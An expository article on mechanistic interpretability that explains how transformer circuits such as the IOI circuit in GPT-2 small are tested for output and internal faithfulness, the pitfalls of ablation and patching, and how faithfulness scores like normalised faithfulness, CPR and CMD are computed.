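# Measuring whether a circuit is faithful to a model's internal computation

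## What a circuit is and how one is tested

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained neural network's weights and internal signals to work out what procedure the network carries out. Much of this research concerns circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, and some of the connections between them, that researchers propose is responsible for a particular task. The search for circuits, by hand or by algorithm, is called circuit discovery. Most of it is done on transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by disabling the rest of the network and checking whether the outputs stay the same. A circuit can pass this test even if it computes the outputs through different steps than the full network does, and how to detect this is an open problem.

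### The transformer as a graph

A transformer language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Between the input and the logits, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this vector as a running sum and calls it the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. The stream does no processing of its own and only carries information between layers.

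Two kinds of component read from the stream and add to it. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at each position separately. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, takes a weighted mix of what it reads there, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Researchers say that a head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer operate independently and that their outputs add up, so it makes sense to treat each head as a separate part. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this literature, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer, so it has 144 heads in total.

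Because the residual stream is a sum, what one component adds is available to every later component. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each node to every later node that can read its output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small when the nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. Researchers can also use a finer graph, with single neurons as nodes or a separate node for each head at each token position.

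A circuit is a subgraph, usually a very small one, that links the input tokens to the logits. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) ran their search algorithm on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year, and the algorithm kept 68 edges. A circuit is always defined for a task, meaning a set of prompts and a measure of the behaviour to be explained. The same head may well do something different on other prompts.

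### Indirect object identification

The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the behaviour mainly by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

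That percentage reflects only which of the two names the model scores higher. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, had the model produce the next token on the benchmark's own IOI prompts, and the model got 92% right. *MIB* lists IOI among the most studied tasks in the field. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% for the same model and chose the task partly because the model fails on some of the prompts.

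One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads, in seven classes, implement roughly this procedure. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the stream. Induction Heads, also active at the second "John", get the same information indirectly. Previous Token Heads have already marked the word after the first "John" with the fact that "John" preceded it, and the Induction Heads match on that mark. The stream at the second "John" then records that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared.

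S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) bring this signal to the last word of the prompt, "to", where it makes the three Name Mover Heads attend less to either "John". Name Mover Heads raise the logit of whichever name they attend to, which is now "Mary". Wang and colleagues tested this copying separately by taking the stream at a name's position and computing what a Name Mover would output if it attended only to that name. The name was among the five tokens the output favoured most in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

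Two classes of heads fit the three-step procedure less well. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that they do this to hedge, which would reduce the model's loss when its prediction is wrong. Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying if the regular Name Movers stop working. Wang and colleagues discovered them while checking that they had not missed any copies of the Name Movers. They disabled all three Name Movers at once and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%.

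The published circuit also covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running throughout. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but the model could no longer do the task when they removed all of those later layers together. The 26 heads do not explain what those layers contribute to IOI.

### Running the test

A list of heads or edges is not enough to run a circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* that a node computes its output from all its inputs, so if the circuit omits an incoming edge, the experimenter has to choose a value to supply in its place. Supplying such a value to remove a component's contribution is called ablation.

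Hanna and colleagues' version of the test goes as follows on the running example. The original prompt is the clean prompt. The experimenter writes a second, corrupted prompt that keeps its form but lacks the information the task depends on. Changing the second "John" to "Sally" does this, since neither "Mary" nor "John" is now a repeat and the model has little reason to prefer one over the other. The experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores the output of every node. Then comes a run on the clean prompt in which every edge outside the circuit carries the stored "Sally" signal, while edges inside the circuit carry the live one. In symbols, the input to a node is the sum, over its incoming edges, of

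i · z + (1 − i) · z′

where i is 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 otherwise, z is the sending node's output in the present run, and z′ is its stored output from the corrupted prompt. With every edge in the circuit, this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt. With none, it is the ordinary model on the corrupted one.

The last step is to compare the logits with those of the untouched model, and to repeat this over many prompts. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges, so nearly all the edges in the network carry activations from the sentence about Sally. If "Mary" still leads "John" by about the usual margin, the circuit's few edges were enough to carry the information. Output faithfulness, which most papers just call "faithfulness", is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's outputs in this test. The procedure is still in standard use. *CircuitKIT*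 (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, includes the same test, which keeps the circuit and ablates every component outside it.

The toolkit does not specify which replacement value to use. The "Sally" test uses resampling ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value on another prompt. Zero ablation, the simplest choice, sets the value to zero. However, zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later components may depend on an earlier component's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average value over a set of prompts.

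The effect of mean ablation depends on which prompts are averaged. The IOI study used prompts that kept the IOI templates but contained three unrelated names, so that Gary and Nora go to the store and Naomi gives somebody a drink. Averaging over these prompts preserves what they all share, such as the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but erases which names occurred and whether any occurred twice. An average over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the repetition, because every one of those prompts contains it. As Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, mean and resampling ablation both delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts.

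Corrupted prompts allow the same kind of control. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes several for this task. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the right answer to "John", so the comparison isolates what the model uses to determine which name is the indirect object. If all the names are replaced, the comparison picks up every component that handles them. For confirming a finished circuit, the paper recommends broad changes like the second, which vary everything the circuit supposedly handles.

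### Comparing the outputs

The softmax makes the ratio of two tokens' probabilities equal to e raised to the difference of their logits, so a logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The measure is unaffected by anything that changes both names' logits equally, such as a component that only promotes names in general. It also suits the architecture, because each component adds its output to the residual stream and so, apart from a rescaling at the end, adds to the logit difference too. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend it for these and other reasons, including that it can reveal components that make the right answer less likely.

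The logit difference between two words doesn't measure changes in the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 49% and "John" 1.4%, and the circuit gives them 10% and 0.29%. The ratio, and therefore the logit difference, is nearly the same, yet the circuit has moved most of Mary's probability to other words. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence captures this change. For the model's distribution P and the circuit's distribution Q, it is the sum of P · log(P/Q) over all tokens. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. In this example it is at least 0.5 in natural-log units, regardless of how the remaining probability is divided among the other words.

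KL divergence also handles the Negative Name Movers better. A circuit that omits them can show a larger logit difference than the full model, which looks like success if the experimenter wants a high logit difference. KL divergence treats a departure from the full model in either direction as an error. However, Heimersheim and Nanda note that it also tracks a lot of variation that may not be of interest.

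Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a circuit because they did not think matching outputs was enough. Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform the task about as well as the whole model (theirs reached 87% of the model's logit difference). Completeness requires it to include everything the model uses for the task, and minimality requires it to contain nothing the task does not need. Completeness has to be tested separately because a circuit can score well on faithfulness without the Backup Name Movers, which the model has in reserve.

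### Finding circuits, and relying on them

Researchers find circuits in four main ways. Wang and colleagues worked by hand, starting at the logits and tracing back one class of heads at a time to find the earlier heads that influenced those already found. Conmy and colleagues used a greedy search that goes through the edges from output to input and drops each edge whose removal barely changes the output. Attribution methods estimate the effect of each edge separately, often from gradients, and keep the edges with the largest effects. Learned-mask methods, such as the one in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), attach an adjustable switch to each edge, train all the switches together by gradient descent, and then round each switch so that its edge is either kept or removed.

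Whichever method produces a circuit, its purpose is to help explain the model. Wang and colleagues used theirs to predict when GPT-2 small would make mistakes. If the model picks "Mary" because "John" is the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence in which Mary had a good day, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When they inserted an extra mention of "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is decent evidence that the circuit describes something real, although they concede that anyone might have found such examples without it. On these prompts, the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the published account does not cover.

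Faithfulness matters more when someone uses a circuit to predict a model's behaviour on untested prompts, or to certify that the model does not rely on some forbidden piece of information. Both uses require the circuit to describe the model's internal computation. A circuit that only matches the model's outputs on the test prompts justifies neither use, and the output score does not always reveal the problem. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports cases in which one discovery method produced two circuits of the same size and the worse one scored higher.

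## Internal faithfulness: the right answer by the same steps

Internal faithfulness is how closely a circuit's intermediate steps match the steps the full model uses to produce the behaviour. These steps are the values that components compute between the prompt and the logits, and how later components use those values. If GPT-2 small solves the IOI task by detecting that "John" is repeated and directing attention away from it, an internally faithful circuit would arrive at "Mary" the same way.

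### Four claims about a circuit

Miller and colleagues want researchers to say more precisely what they claim about a circuit. There are at least four possible claims, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. The circuit gives the same outputs as the full model on the task's prompts.
2. It also gives the same outputs on new prompts.
3. When an experimenter makes the same change inside the circuit and inside the full model, the two outputs change in the same way.
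4. The full model produces the behaviour through the circuit's intermediate values, each of them plays the same role in both, and the circuit leaves out nothing that the model uses.

Output faithfulness covers only the task's prompts, while internal faithfulness is the claim about intermediate values and their roles.

A circuit that gives the same answers as the model on the task's prompts may give different answers on new ones. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports an example in small transformers, using prompts like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. In all the prompts used to find the circuits, the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also get the right pronoun by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The search often found circuits that did this. They failed when both names had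 the same gender, although the full model completed 81% of those prompts correctly.

Testing on more inputs helps but may not separate the candidate circuits. *How far can observation take us*, a blog post on toy networks, calls a circuit observationally faithful over a set of inputs if it gives the same output as the full model on all of them. Its main example is a tiny network that computes XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several subcircuits got all four possible inputs right. Adding noise to the inputs, or multiplying them by ten, did not separate the best two.

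*Poking and editing the circuits*, from the same series, compares these two candidates by intervention, which means overwriting a component's value during a run. Overwriting a component that the circuit includes should change the circuit's output as it changes the model's, while overwriting one that the circuit omits should leave the model's output alone. One candidate did slightly better when the included components were set to values in their normal range. However, setting the omitted components to extreme values changed the full model's output for both candidates. How much this counts against the circuits is debatable, since those values would not occur in ordinary use.

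A circuit can match a model's outputs without using the same steps. Researchers use cross-layer transcoders, which are trained substitutes for a model's MLP layers, to trace circuits because their units are easier to interpret. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that these substitutes can turn a chain of dependent steps into a sum of single steps, as happened in a toy model whose true circuit the researchers knew. The explanation matched the toy model's behaviour but described a shallower computation than the model performs.

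### Performance, plausibility and size

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit's outputs match the model's, rather than the right answers. GPT-2 small gets some IOI prompts wrong, so a circuit that got them all right would be less faithful than one that made the same mistakes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, then looked for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss on each task. Loss measures error against the right answer, so this search does not reward a circuit for reproducing the model's mistakes.

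Gao and colleagues also warn that an explanation can look plausible without reflecting the model's computation. Besides measuring loss, they interpreted circuits for three tasks by hand, spending about a day on each. One of these circuits determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list. They concluded that the model averages a bracket signal over the whole prompt, so a long enough list should dilute the signal and cause errors. The full model did make errors on long nested lists. This successful prediction is better evidence for their explanation than its plausibility, because an explanation that only sounded right probably wouldn't have led to it.

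A smaller circuit is easier to read but not necessarily more faithful. The complete network is the largest possible circuit, and it matches its own computation perfectly. Removing components shortens the description but can make it less accurate, depending on what those components were doing. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy" even for interpretability.

### Components that cancel

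A circuit can pass the usual tests and still be wrong, even in a model with only three components. Suppose the model outputs h₁ + h₂ + h₃, where h₁ = x, h₂ = x and h₃ = −x, and x averages zero over the prompts. The full model then outputs x. All three components also average zero, so under mean ablation the output is the sum of the components kept, as follows.

| Components kept | Output |
|---|---|
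| h₁, h₂, h₃ (the full model) | x |
| h₁ | x |
| h₂ | x |
| h₃ | −x |
| h₁, h₂ | 2x |
| h₁, h₃ | 0 |
| h₂, h₃ | 0 |
| none | 0 |

Suppose a researcher proposes the circuit {h₁}. Ablating the other two components gives an output of x + 0 + 0 = x, which matches the model on every input. Removing only h₁ from the intact model gives 0 + x − x = 0, so the behaviour is gone. Together, these results make h₁ look both sufficient and necessary. Gao and colleagues validate their circuits with this pair of tests, although they say that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness and that their circuits do not fully meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing.

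Yet {h₁} omits two components that are active whenever x is not zero. The circuit {h₂} does equally well on both tests, by the same arithmetic. Ablating h₃ alone reveals the omission, because the output becomes x + x + 0 = 2x. If {h₁} were the whole explanation, the output would not change.

Wang and colleagues' completeness test also misses the error. It removes the same components from the circuit and from the full model and compares the results. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that the test only removes parts of the circuit, so it cannot show what adding an omitted component would do. For {h₁}, the circuit and the model both give x if the researcher removes nothing, and both give 0 if the researcher removes h₁. These are the only two cases and the results match in both, so the incomplete circuit gets a perfect score.

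Resampling ablation has the same weakness when all the replacement values come from one prompt. If x takes the value x′ on that prompt, the circuit outputs x + x′ − x′, which is still x. If the values of h₂ and h₃ came from two different prompts, they would not cancel.

A better test ablates the omitted components in different combinations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) builds this into its definition of an inactive component, so that two components that matter but cancel each other out don't count as inactive. The paper is about parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into a sum of parts instead of taking whole heads or neurons as the units. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) develops the method further, and calls a decomposition mechanistically faithful if every set of parts that includes the important ones is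 sufficient to compute the output. The circuit {h₁} fails this standard because adding h₂ gives 2x and adding h₃ gives 0, and only the set of all three components passes.

Nobody can try every combination of ablations in a real network, since the 144 heads of GPT-2 small alone have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) samples the combinations by scaling down the unimportant parts by random amounts. Bushnaq and colleagues instead use an optimiser to find ablations that do as much damage as possible.

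Trained models contain some components that oppose one another, such as the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small, and others that duplicate one another. Gao and colleagues found that two attention layers were writing nearly the same signal for the bracket task. To check that the later signal was redundant, they replaced it with a linear function of the earlier one, which raised the model's loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 for deleting it. They then simplified the circuit by dropping the later layer's contribution and rescaling the earlier one's. They warn that rescaling components without such a check can conceal other information stored in them.

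### Many explanations for one behaviour

In the three-component model, anyone can read the correct circuit off the equations. Researchers know every weight in a trained network but have no independent record of which steps those weights implement, so they cannot directly compare a circuit with those steps.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how far the usual criteria narrow down the possible explanations. Their network, trained to compute XOR, had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could enumerate every circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in every way consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid labellings on average, giving more than 45,000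 explanations.

Many of these explanations are incompatible. For example, a network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and combine the results. Both methods give the right answer, but their intermediate values mean different things.

Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. This criterion is stricter because the experimenter intervenes, overwriting the neurons that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's intermediate values and checking that the output changes as it would in the algorithm. They tried two algorithms by hand on the same network and found 159 placements that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm. So passing an intervention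 test perfectly was not enough to identify one algorithm or one location.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Preferring the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation.

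These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four ideal inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A language task would rule out more wrong explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears at scale.

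Some of the variety among circuits may also be harmless. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as producing D after seeing A B C D and later A B C. They varied how common the tokens were in the training data, and the search returned different edges for common and rare tokens. But the edges specific to one frequency range also worked on the others. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

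Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable sets of edges for the same mechanism. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two. They looked only for differences in wiring between components, not for differences within a component. Their result also doesn't resolve the conflict that Méloux and colleagues found between algorithms, since those explanations disagree about what the neurons represent.

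### Backups and changing roles

Ablation can change the computation it is supposed to measure. Disabling the Name Mover Heads barely lowers the logit difference, because the Backup Name Mover Heads compensate. Taken at face value, the small drop would make the Name Movers seem unimportant. Makou and colleagues, citing McGrath and colleagues (2023), note that redundant and compensatory pathways can make many edges individually dispensable.

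Detecting a backup requires ablating it together with the main component, because ablating either one alone may change very little even though the model needs one of them. Cancelling components require the opposite. In the three-component model, ablating h₂ and h₃ together hid their effects, and ablating just one exposed them. A test that always removes components one at a time will therefore miss backups, and a test that always removes everything outside the circuit will miss cancellations.

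It is unclear whether a backup belongs in the circuit. It may contribute almost nothing on an ordinary prompt, so an account of the model's steps there could leave it out, but an account of what the model would do after losing its Name Movers has to include it. A circuit can therefore describe the ordinary steps correctly and still make wrong predictions about some interventions, which is why the four claims are only roughly in order of strength.

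*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* cites earlier findings that the same component can have different functions on different parts of the input distribution, so a role established on IOI prompts may not hold elsewhere. Ablation can also change the roles of the remaining components by altering their inputs. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* found nodes whose roles differed between the full model and the circuit.

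Rewording the prompts can change which circuit the search finds. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose a singular or plural verb. In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no edges with those for the other. They argue that it may be infeasible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways. They may well be right, but the findings of Makou and colleagues call for caution, because circuits with different edges can still carry out the same computation.

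### Patching through a dormant pathway

Some researchers look for mechanisms in a subspace of a component's activation vector, meaning one or more directions in the vector. Subspace patching replaces only the part of the vector in that subspace with its value from another prompt. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this can change the output as though a feature of the prompt had changed, even when the model doesn't represent and use that feature in the subspace.

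For example, suppose the activation vector has three entries, a = x, b = 0 and c = x, and the output is c + 2b. The output is ordinarily x, and it comes entirely from c. Entry a contains the same information as c, but no later step uses it. Entry b would change the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero.

Now a researcher patches the direction halfway between a and b, using a prompt on which x has the value x′. This adds (x′ − x)/2 to both entries. The output becomes x + 2 · (x′ − x)/2 = x′, the same as the other prompt would have produced. The patch activates b with information from a, which is disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues call this kind of route a dormant parallel pathway. They do not reject subspace patching altogether, and they examine what further evidence would show that a subspace is faithful to the model.

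In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended their method, which uses gradient descent to find subspaces that correspond to the variables of a proposed algorithm. According to Méloux and colleagues, one of the reply's arguments is that researchers can still use an explanation found this way to predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once the two sides say what they want to use an explanation for.

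That is a reasonable way to settle it, but Makelov and colleagues' warning still applies to anyone who wants internal faithfulness. The patch in the example works every time for a researcher who only wants to change the output, but it would mislead one who wants to know where the model gets its answer, because the patched direction does not include c.

### Whether there is one computation to match

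One view is that a network reaches its answer by particular steps, and that current tests are too weak to identify them. A network's weights and prompt determine its intermediate values, apart from small rounding differences between machines, and researchers can record all of these values. Bushnaq and colleagues use parameter decomposition, which looks for parts that add up to the network's weights. The parts must be as simple as possible, only a few may matter on any given input, and the rest must be removable in any combination. The researchers consider parts that meet these conditions strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms, and report that the method can recover known mechanisms in toy models. Méloux and colleagues suggest borrowing stricter requirements from the theory of causal abstraction, under which an explanation must account for all the lower-level states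 and give a causal justification for anything it excludes.

The opposing view is that a complete record of the arithmetic is not yet an explanation, and any explanation depends on how someone chooses to simplify it. *Poking and editing the circuits* treats the boundary between a circuit and the rest of the model as such a choice. Makou and colleagues found that measured accuracy rose by as much as 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing edge of a circuit's components instead of only the edges the search had selected. They relate their results to the idea that causal structure can look different at different levels of description. Méloux and colleagues point to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Even Bushnaq and colleagues add in a footnote that one would first have to accept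 that "ground truth" mechanisms exist in non-toy networks.

In the three-component model, whether {h₁} is a correct account depends on how a researcher groups the components into nodes. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are separate nodes, {h₁} is wrong because it leaves out two active components. If the researcher treats h₂ and h₃ as one node, that node always outputs zero and {h₁} is a complete account. Grouping h₁ with h₃ makes {h₂} complete instead. The outputs on these prompts are the same under every grouping, so they give no reason to prefer one, but other prompts might. If h₃ stopped responding on some new kind of prompt, the output would double, and only the account with three separate nodes would explain the change.

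Researchers can test a claim of internal faithfulness only after they specify the nodes, prompts and interventions it covers. Even then, more than one explanation may pass. Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behaviour and the type of explanation in advance, and many incompatible explanations still passed their tests.

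## Scores that compare outputs

Researchers can't measure internal faithfulness directly, so they report proxy scores. The most common ones compare the circuit's outputs with the full model's. These scores differ in which part of the output they compare and how they combine results from many prompts into one number, and these choices can make the same circuit look excellent or poor.

### Recovered logit difference

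The simplest score is the share of the model's logit difference between the right and wrong answers that the circuit recovers. This is m(C)/m(M), where m(M) is the full model's average logit difference on a task and m(C) is the circuit's. If the model averages 4.0 and the circuit 3.7, the circuit recovers 92.5%. A circuit does well on this score if, on average, it favors the right answer over the wrong one by at least as much as the full model does.

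The trouble with this ratio is that a circuit containing nothing may still get credit. If an experimenter ablates every component, which gives what researchers call the empty circuit, the output may still favour the right answer a little. Normalised faithfulness corrects for this by subtracting the empty circuit's value, m(∅), from both averages:

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If the average logit difference is 3.7 for the circuit, 4.0 for the full model and 0.5 for the empty circuit, the score is (3.7 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 0.91. If the empty circuit averaged 3.0, the score would drop to 0.70, because most of the full model's logit difference would be present even without the circuit. Mueller and colleagues use this formula in *MIB* because scores of 0 and 1 have clear meanings. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and a score of 1 means it has the same logit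 difference as the full model.

Under resampling ablation, the empty circuit is the model running on the corrupted prompt. The denominator is then the change in the model's output between the corrupted prompt and the clean one, and the score is the share of that change the circuit reproduces. Wu and colleagues define faithfulness this way, although they mostly measure the output as a difference in probabilities instead of logits.

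Wang and colleagues instead scored their IOI circuit by averaging the logit difference over prompts for the model and for the circuit, then taking the distance between the two averages, |m(M) − m(C)|. The circuit's average was 87% of the model's 3.56, so the distance was about 0.46. The 87% is a plain ratio, with no empty circuit's score subtracted. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored the same 26 heads with the normalised formula on their own prompts and got 0.956 under mean ablation. "The faithfulness of the IOI circuit" could therefore mean either number, and other kinds of ablation give different numbers.

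Adding Wang and colleagues' completeness and minimality criteria to faithfulness doesn't guarantee a unique circuit either. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that a circuit can satisfy all three criteria and still contain a smaller circuit that satisfies them too.

### Scores above 1

Normalised faithfulness has no upper limit. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) report a score of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters. They studied garden path sentences, which at first suggest one structure and turn out to have another. The fragment "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, which means that the politician signed the bill, or with "was", which makes the bill the subject of a new clause. The score used the logit difference between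 these two continuations. The circuit's 65 nodes were features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a small number of more interpretable signals.

A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out components that oppose the behaviour, such as the Negative Name Movers in IOI. Suppose the average logit difference is 4.0 for the full model and 0.5 for the empty circuit, and that some components add 6.5 while others subtract 3.0. A circuit with only the first group reaches 7.0 and scores (7.0 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or about 1.86. Hanna and Mueller suspect something similar in their circuit, which probably lacks many features that favour the garden path reading. As they lowered the threshold for including features, the score moved slowly towards 1, with some reversals. The circuit needed many hundreds of features to get close to 1, more than they could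 interpret by hand.

Hanna and Mueller's circuit for another type of garden path sentence had 155 features and scored only 0.20. For both scores, they kept the embedding and first-layer features on even when the circuit excluded them, because these features mostly detect individual words. They don't claim to have found the full mechanism in either case, and they restrict their conclusions to the most influential features.

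### Performance and distance from the model

A score of 3.48 is a success if the researcher wants to find components that help produce a behaviour, but it is further from the target than 0.20 if the researcher wants to describe everything the model does. Mueller and colleagues split the score in two because they found that researchers had used "faithfulness" for both aims in published work, and had sometimes searched for circuits with one aim in mind and scored them by the other.

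Both of their scores evaluate a discovery method over a range of circuit sizes, so that the result does not depend on where somebody set the threshold. Let k be the proportion of the model's edges that the circuit keeps and f(k) its normalised faithfulness at that size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best:

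CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

If a method's circuits scored 1.5 at nearly every size, its CPR would be close to 1.5, which is better than the 1.0 of a method whose circuits matched the model at every size. But its CMD would be close to 0.5, which is much worse than the other method's 0.

Mueller and colleagues compute f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and join the points with straight lines. A method that recovered nothing until it kept the whole network would have a CMD of about 0.75, because f would stay at zero up to half the edges, which adds 0.5, and then rise in a straight line to 1, which adds 0.25. Selecting edges at random gave a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75. The table shows CMD for the main types of method on three of the benchmark's model-task pairs. Qwen-2.5 is a language model with half a billion parameters, and the multiple-choice questions ask about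 the colour of an object named in the prompt.

| Type of method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution by edge, with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Attribution by node, with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
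| Information flow, without ablation | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Edge attribution with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the clean prompt, did best overall on both CMD and CPR. Patching each edge exactly did much worse on Qwen-2.5, which is odd because edge attribution only approximates the effect of that patching. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they ran the exact method, which is slow, on too few examples. They add that measuring edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together, though the learned mask, which is learned over all edges together, wasn't the best either. The mask did less well on CPR, as expected, because it is trained to preserve the model's behaviour. Node-level circuits did poorly partly because the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, so each node makes the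 circuit much larger.

CMD gives little weight to the small circuits that people interpret. Because k runs evenly from 0 to 1, circuits with less than 2% of the edges contribute only about 2% of the area. A method that recovered nothing at 2% of the edges and below, and everything from 5% upwards, would have a CMD of about 0.03. That equals the score of the best attribution methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, but the method's circuits would be useless at the sizes Hanna and colleagues look for.

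### Averaging over prompts

Normalised faithfulness also depends on whether the researcher averages or divides first. For example, on two prompts where the empty circuit's value is zero, the model's logit differences might be 4 and 0.5 and the circuit's 4 and 1.5, so the circuit matches the model on the first prompt and is off by one logit on the second. Averaging first gives 2.75/2.25, or 1.22, which is fairly close to the score of 1 for a perfect match. Dividing first gives 1 and 3, which average to 2, as though the circuit doubled the effect.

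Averaging first can also let errors cancel. If the circuit had values of 3 and 1.5, both averages would be 2.25 and the score would be a perfect 1, even though the circuit is off by one logit on each prompt.

Zhang and colleagues divide one average by another. Hanna and Mueller average the ratios for individual prompts, which makes their 3.48 harder to interpret because a few prompts on which the model's own effect is tiny could have raised it.

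Wu and colleagues found that scores for single prompts varied widely, even when each prompt had its own circuit. They measured unfaithfulness, the distance of normalised faithfulness from 1, so 0 is best. In one template for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20. For that prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, and adding more edges raised this to about 80.

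The score can jump as the circuit grows, so a good value at one size may be luck. Wu and colleagues therefore define a "pessimistic" version, the worst unfaithfulness at the chosen size or any larger one. This version never rises as the circuit grows. In practice, they take the worst value among the sizes they tested.

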